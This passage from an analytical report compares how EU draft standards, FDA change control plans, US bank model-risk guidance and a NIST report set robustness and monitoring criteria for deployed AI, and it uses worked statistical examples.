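Here $A$ is performance on any metric that suits the task. If the drop is below the threshold, the system counts as robust to that change under the draft. With a ten-point threshold, model B from the earlier comparison would pass with its drop of 8 points, and model A would fail with its drop of 15, although model A is more accurate on the shifted data. The rule also doesn't account for chance, so a system whose true drop is exactly at the threshold would pass about half the time.

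Targeted tests look at individual cases instead of averages. The tester alters an input in a known way, checks whether the output responds as it should, and compares the share of failures with a threshold:

$$\frac{\text{failed tests}}{\text{all tests}} < \delta$$

The draft takes its examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. A tester can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web link to a social media post, and see whether the output changes. Another test adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that the model doesn't become noticeably less confident that the text is positive. These tests don't require labels, so they are easy to repeat after deployment, but a model passes even if it gives the same wrong answer both times.

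For rare failures, the draft borrows from reliability engineering. The tester estimates the probability that a random change within a stated range will break a robustness property, and requires

$$P(\text{violation}) < p_c$$

for a critical probability $p_c$ chosen in advance. Plain random sampling soon becomes impractical. If $n$ samples produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on the probability is about $3/n$, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million samples. One alternative is multi-level splitting, which treats a very rare event as a chain of more common ones. Six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance, given the stage before, make up a one-in-a-million event, and a few thousand samples can give a rough estimate of it.

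The same part of Clause 7 suggests measuring how uncertain the network is. One measure is the entropy of its output,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability it gives to answer $k$. The draft treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of robustness. That is doubtful as a general rule, because a network can be confident and fragile at once. The COVID-19 model that DeGrave and colleagues studied was almost certain that one X-ray showed no disease, until they swapped a marker at its edge. Another measure, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network, runs the same input many times and records how much the predictions vary.

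Two further methods are suitable only for comparing networks. One estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's decision. If the chosen answer leads the runner-up by a score of $g$, and a change of size 1 in the input can reduce that lead by at most $L$, the decision can't change until the input has moved by at least

$$\frac{g}{L}$$

The method has to estimate $L$ from sampled points, so the result is not a guarantee. The other method measures how sharply the network's outputs curve as its inputs vary, on the theory that simpler outputs are more robust.

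Clause 7 contains no numerical threshold for any of these measures. The organisation has to choose a threshold beforehand for the performance drop, the targeted tests and the probability of a violation, based on the task, the context and good practice. The life-cycle clauses require it to justify that choice in writing. Fixing the metric and the threshold first guards against robustness hacking, but a provider can still choose a lenient threshold.

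### Applying the draft to an emergency call system

Suppose a provider sells a neural network that listens to emergency calls in Munich and flags those that immediately need an ambulance. The Act lists emergency call classification as a high-risk use. The provider defines the domain as the German spoken in Germany and measures recall, the share of urgent calls that the system flags. Before testing, the provider decides to accept a drop in recall of less than 5 percentage points for street noise and less than 12 for Austrian callers.

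| Test recordings | Urgent calls | Flagged | Recall | Drop | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | | |
| The same calls with street noise | 1,000 | 920 | 92% | 3 points | 5 points |
| Austrian callers | 300 | 255 | 85% | 10 points | 12 points |

The system passes both tests, although it misses 15% of urgent Austrian calls, three times the usual share. The 95% interval for the Austrian drop is about 6 to 14 points, so the true drop could be above the threshold. The system would have failed with a threshold of 8 points.

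An assessor could use the draft to check whether:

- the provider wrote down the domain, the changes and the thresholds before the test, with reasons;
- a repeat of the tests gives results below the thresholds;
- the Austrian recordings differ from the German ones mainly in dialect, and not also in the quality of the phones;
- the provider tested meaningful combinations, such as an Austrian caller on a noisy street;
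- the provider collects recent calls and retests the system as often as its own risk assessment requires.

The provider still decides:

- where the domain ends, and which callers outside it to test;
- which kinds of noise to include, and how loud;
- which of the suitable metrics to report;
- how large a drop to accept;
- how often to retest, and whether people will label the new calls.

An assessor can challenge a weak justification. If a tenth of the callers in Munich were Austrian, for example, the provider would struggle to defend a domain that excluded them. But the draft gives the assessor no figure to compare with the provider's 12 points, and in most cases the Act lets providers assess themselves.

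The provider could also deal with Austrian callers by organisational means. The draft allows a system to hand over to a human operator when it detects conditions it can't handle. The test would then measure how reliably the system detects Austrian German, and the callers' safety would depend on both that detection and the operator.

### Separate standards for each domain?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards will always leave too many of these decisions open. They point out that the Commission's request calls for verifiable specifications, specifications for particular domains where relevant, and at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

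To show how much robustness depends on context, they compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested a kidney cancer model with six types of deliberate attack on its tissue images. Others trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from Shenzhen in China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. The tasks were similar, but the tests had almost nothing in common. This is good evidence that different teams choose different tests, but not that each team chose the right one. Someone could tamper with a chest X-ray too, and tissue images also vary between hospitals, as Camelyon17 showed.

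Tamponi and colleagues propose three layers:

1. General standards would define common terms and principles.
2. Standards for each domain, such as healthcare, would list the changes that a system may encounter, their causes and ways to reduce the harm.
3. A shared repository, run by the European standards organisations, would list suitable tests, metrics, benchmarks and thresholds, along with their limitations. It would also point providers to regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions.

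Providers could propose new tests for the repository and report how existing ones had worked. These contributions would be purely informative until the standards organisations updated their official recommendations. For the emergency call system, a domain standard might require tests the provider could otherwise omit, on regional dialects and on callers who whisper or panic.

The case for general standards comes partly from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which in 2024 recommended a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. The JRC also recommended making the general requirements clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible to do both, but they accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. That advantage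 has grown since they wrote. In July 2026 the European committee had 35 standards under development and 18 published, and it has since had to start again on accuracy and robustness. Separate standards for a dozen domains would probably arrive long after the legal requirements apply.

So far, the European committee has kept to the general approach. The planned accuracy standard is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The computer vision draft is more specific, but it is organised by task and deliberately leaves out the details of each use. It would therefore list the same metrics for a melanoma detector and a warehouse camera if both classify objects.

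A repository could be quicker to build than a set of domain standards, but someone would have to maintain it and vet what providers submit. Tamponi and colleagues themselves say the OECD's existing catalogue of tools and metrics is out of date. Providers would also have an incentive to propose tests that their own systems pass. And the repository would have to keep some test questions for language models secret so that the models are not trained on them.

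The two approaches can be combined. Both medical studies measured AUROC before and after the change, which suggests that a general standard can set the procedure even when the tests differ. Whatever the domain, it could require every provider to report accuracy under the changed conditions as well as the drop in accuracy, include a confidence interval, and compare later results with the original score. Experts in each domain could then list the changes worth testing, starting in fields such as medical imaging, where researchers have already documented many failures.

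Even detailed domain standards could not specify every number. Michigan and Emory needed very different alert thresholds for the same sepsis model, so a standard could not prescribe a single threshold for both, but it could require each hospital to set one using its own patients' records.

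## Robustness and monitoring rules in the United States

European rules leave most thresholds to the company that sells an AI system, and in most cases let it assess its own compliance. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can also choose the thresholds for future updates, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them before the device goes on sale. Banks set limits for their own models and compare predictions with what customers later do. NIST, the US standards institute, has described the difficulties of monitoring AI in general but has not set requirements.

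### Approving a model's updates in advance

A device maker must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That is a heavy burden if the maker wants to retrain a model every few months. A predetermined change control plan removes the need for repeat applications. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

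1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the test results that the maker will accept.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

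The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but a plan has legal force once the agency has authorised it along with the device. A maker that departs from its plan can face seizure of the device or a court injunction.

One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level suggest the patient is becoming unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must have a significantly lower false alarm rate, and its sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original's. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose that the original catches 90% of unstable episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. A strict version of the test requires the whole 95% interval for the change in sensitivity to lie above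 −3 points. The figures in the table apply if the maker runs both versions on the same episodes and they disagree on 3.5% of them.

| Test episodes | Original catches | New version catches | Change | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 179 | −0.5 points | −3.1 to 2.1 | Fail |
| 1,000 | 900 | 895 | −0.5 points | −1.7 to 0.7 | Pass |

The maker with 200 episodes fails because it has too little data to rule out a larger loss. A version whose true sensitivity was exactly 3 points lower would pass this test about 2.5% of the time, compared with about half the time under ISO's draft rule for neural networks.

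The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version immediately before it. If the maker compared it only with the previous version, five updates that each lowered sensitivity by 2 percentage points could all pass a test that allows a 3-point drop, even though together they would reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

If a new version fails, the maker has to record the failure and may not release the update. It can repeat the test only if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Repeated retraining would weaken this protection. If a maker trained ten versions that were all exactly 3 points worse and tested each on fresh data, the chance of at least one passing would be $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22%. If makers reuse test data, developers gradually learn what is in it, and the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

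The test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. This is a sensible precaution, given that Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly at hospitals that were not in its development data.

### What a plan can cover

In another FDA example, a maker has tested software for analysing skin lesions with one camera and plans to extend it to smartphones. The plan sets minimum specifications for the phones' cameras and a minimum performance for the software. The maker can add two phones that meet both requirements without a new application. It would need a new application to use a heat-sensing camera, because the plan didn't mention that technology, or to offer a version for patients to use by themselves, because that brings risks the plan didn't consider. Requiring a performance test as well as a camera specification is wise, since a camera can meet the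 specification and still produce images on which the model misses more melanomas.

A test depends on its reference standard, the method for establishing the right answer for each patient, as much as on its inputs. In an FDA example about ventilator settings, a maker retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard, so it must apply again. This is reasonable, because a new reference standard can raise a score without any improvement in the model. The FDA also asks whether errors in the reference standard tend to match the model's errors. If the doctors who supply the right answers miss the same faint signs of disease as the model, the test counts the model's misses as correct and the score is too high.

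A plan can allow different updates at different hospitals if it describes the local conditions that justify them. This would suit a model such as Epic's, whose alert thresholds differ between hospitals, but the maker would have to test each local version.

### When the hospital changes and the model does not

A change control plan covers changes to the model. If the maker leaves the model alone while a hospital's patients or equipment change, accuracy can fall without any breach of the plan. The plan can name drift as a trigger for retraining, but the maker proposes the triggers, and the FDA doesn't count it as a deviation if the maker decides not to make a planned change.

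The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they release updates. Its questions for them include whether they have a plan for monitoring performance in real use and, if not, why they don't need one. In a separate draft, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the agency is firmer and recommends that manufacturers generally have such a plan.

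The FDA also asked for public comment on how to monitor AI-enabled medical devices on 30 September 2025, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency acknowledges that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asks which metrics hospitals and makers use, over what period, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they define a decline in performance. It states that the request doesn't propose any policy.

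In its request, the FDA treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same thing. If a rule adopted that wording, a maker could claim to monitor drift with a test on the inputs alone, which would miss concept drift.

Two further steps followed in 2026, but neither sets a required level of accuracy. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text. It asked for views on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's two scales for judging risk: how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output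 could do. Software that explains a diagnosis to a patient would rank lower on the first scale than software that can order treatment. The Chamber supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. Even with refined scales, the FDA would need a way to set an acceptable error rate based on a device's position on them.

In December, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that a group of US hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent evaluations. More than 1,600 authorised AI devices are on the market. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so if data collection starts only after that, a full year of data won't be available until about March 2028.

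This could become the best public evidence of how accurate medical AI is once deployed, but only if the hospitals supply confirmed diagnoses. A dashboard that only counted alerts would have the same weakness as the count of sepsis alerts during the pandemic. Hospitals that volunteer may also have better records and more technical staff than most, so their results may overstate accuracy at other hospitals.

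Hospitals that buy a device before then have to make their own arrangements. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advises buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

### Comparing a bank's predictions with outcomes

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how US banks should manage the risks of their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The consulting firm Protiviti (2026) lists conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis as the three core elements of validation in the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps all three.

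To assess **conceptual soundness**, reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data and ask whether there is good reason to expect the model to work. For complex models, the regulators suggest studying which inputs drive the predictions or comparing the model with others, though a comparison can miss a shortcut that both models have learned.

**Ongoing monitoring** checks whether a model still performs as expected after changes in the bank's products, its customers or the market. The bank can use drift tests for this.

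In **outcomes analysis**, the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 5% of 1,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 68 of them do. If defaults are independent, the gap between 68 and the expected 50, in standard deviations, is

$$\frac{68 - 50}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}} \approx 2.6$$

This gap is unlikely to be due to chance if the model is right. In a recession, though, many borrowers get into financial trouble together, so chance can produce larger gaps than the formula implies.

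The bank's own limits determine whether it has to do anything about the 68 defaults. The guidance refers to the bank's "established performance thresholds" but contains no figures. If the bank investigates only when defaults exceed the prediction by more than half, it would not investigate until it had more than 75. The word "established" suggests that the limit should exist before the results arrive, but the regulators don't require the bank to write it down in advance or get their approval, whereas a device maker must do both for its update plan.

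Outcomes analysis can detect concept drift, which a drift test on the inputs cannot, but the evidence arrives late. The guidance mentions data limitations in general but doesn't discuss the missing outcomes of rejected applicants.

The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or training data, but the regulators still recommend that the bank monitor the model and compare its outputs with outcomes, which it can do using only those outputs and its own records.

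### Looser guidance that leaves out generative models

The 2026 guidance is explicitly not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the Federal Reserve and the OCC set no minimum size in 2011.

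The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI models, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to these tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. They had not yet issued the request on 9 July, when the consulting firm CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

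The exclusion can apply to only part of a lending decision. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and passes an income figure to a statistical model, which predicts whether the applicant will repay. The guidance covers the statistical model but not the language model. The bank should still notice some of the language model's mistakes, because the guidance recommends checking input quality. But if the provider updates the language model and it starts counting transfers between the applicant's own accounts as income, the statistical model could become less accurate even though nobody has changed it.

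### NIST's survey of monitoring problems

NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), a report by Rao and colleagues on monitoring deployed AI, pays particular attention to generative systems. They started with 23 papers and expanded the set to 87 by following citations and workshop participants' suggestions. They also held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments by theme. This method can show that practitioners run into a problem, but not how common it is, since a few comments may be enough for the report to include it.

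The report divides monitoring into six categories. The one closest to deployed accuracy is functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended. The others cover infrastructure, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. For functionality, participants were more concerned with finding good methods and tools than with what to measure, whereas for compliance they mostly wanted to know what to monitor. This fits the state of the rules, which don't set a threshold against which a company could monitor its compliance.

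Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps, which are neglected areas, from barriers, which are known obstacles to good monitoring. In its summary of the report, NIST lists detecting drift and declining performance as a barrier, and the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods as a gap. Participants didn't know whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. They also complained that it was unclear what to do after a monitor detected something unusual. For banks, SR 26-2 recommends planning this response both before and after approving a model for use.

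The report contains no acceptance criteria, and NIST leaves open how often to monitor and whether the effort should depend on the level of risk. Federal agencies have somewhat more direction for their own systems. Rao and colleagues cite Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21 for its continuous monitoring requirements for those agencies.

### Who sets the criteria, and when

| | Device with a change control plan | Bank model under SR 26-2 | AI system under NIST AI 800-4 |
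|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | The maker, with FDA review | The bank | No one named |
| Are they fixed before the test? | Yes, for planned updates | Implied by "established" thresholds | Not addressed |
| What happens after a failure? | The maker doesn't release the update | The bank considers adjusting or rebuilding the model | Left open |
| What is unclear? | How much an unchanged model may decline | How lenient the thresholds may be, and what applies to generative models | Which methods and standards to trust |

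Only the FDA's approach clearly requires the criteria to be set before the test and reviewed by someone other than the maker. Its guidance gives no general figure, as with the EU's "appropriate level" of accuracy, but the maker has to propose one and persuade the agency that it is good enough. Hospitals may not see that figure, because the information for users can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial details. A hospital could then know that an update had passed the test without knowing how many more patients the model was allowed to miss.

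The bank guidance deals better with a model that stays the same while the world changes, because it recommends comparing predictions with outcomes for as long as the bank uses the model. The FDA could add a similar check. For example, the maker of the intensive care software could commit to reviewing 300 randomly chosen unstable episodes every quarter, including those without an alarm, and to warning hospitals if sensitivity fell below 87%. An estimate near 87% from 300 episodes has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the maker would also have to state in advance whether it would warn hospitals as soon as the estimate fell below 87%, or only once the top of that range did.
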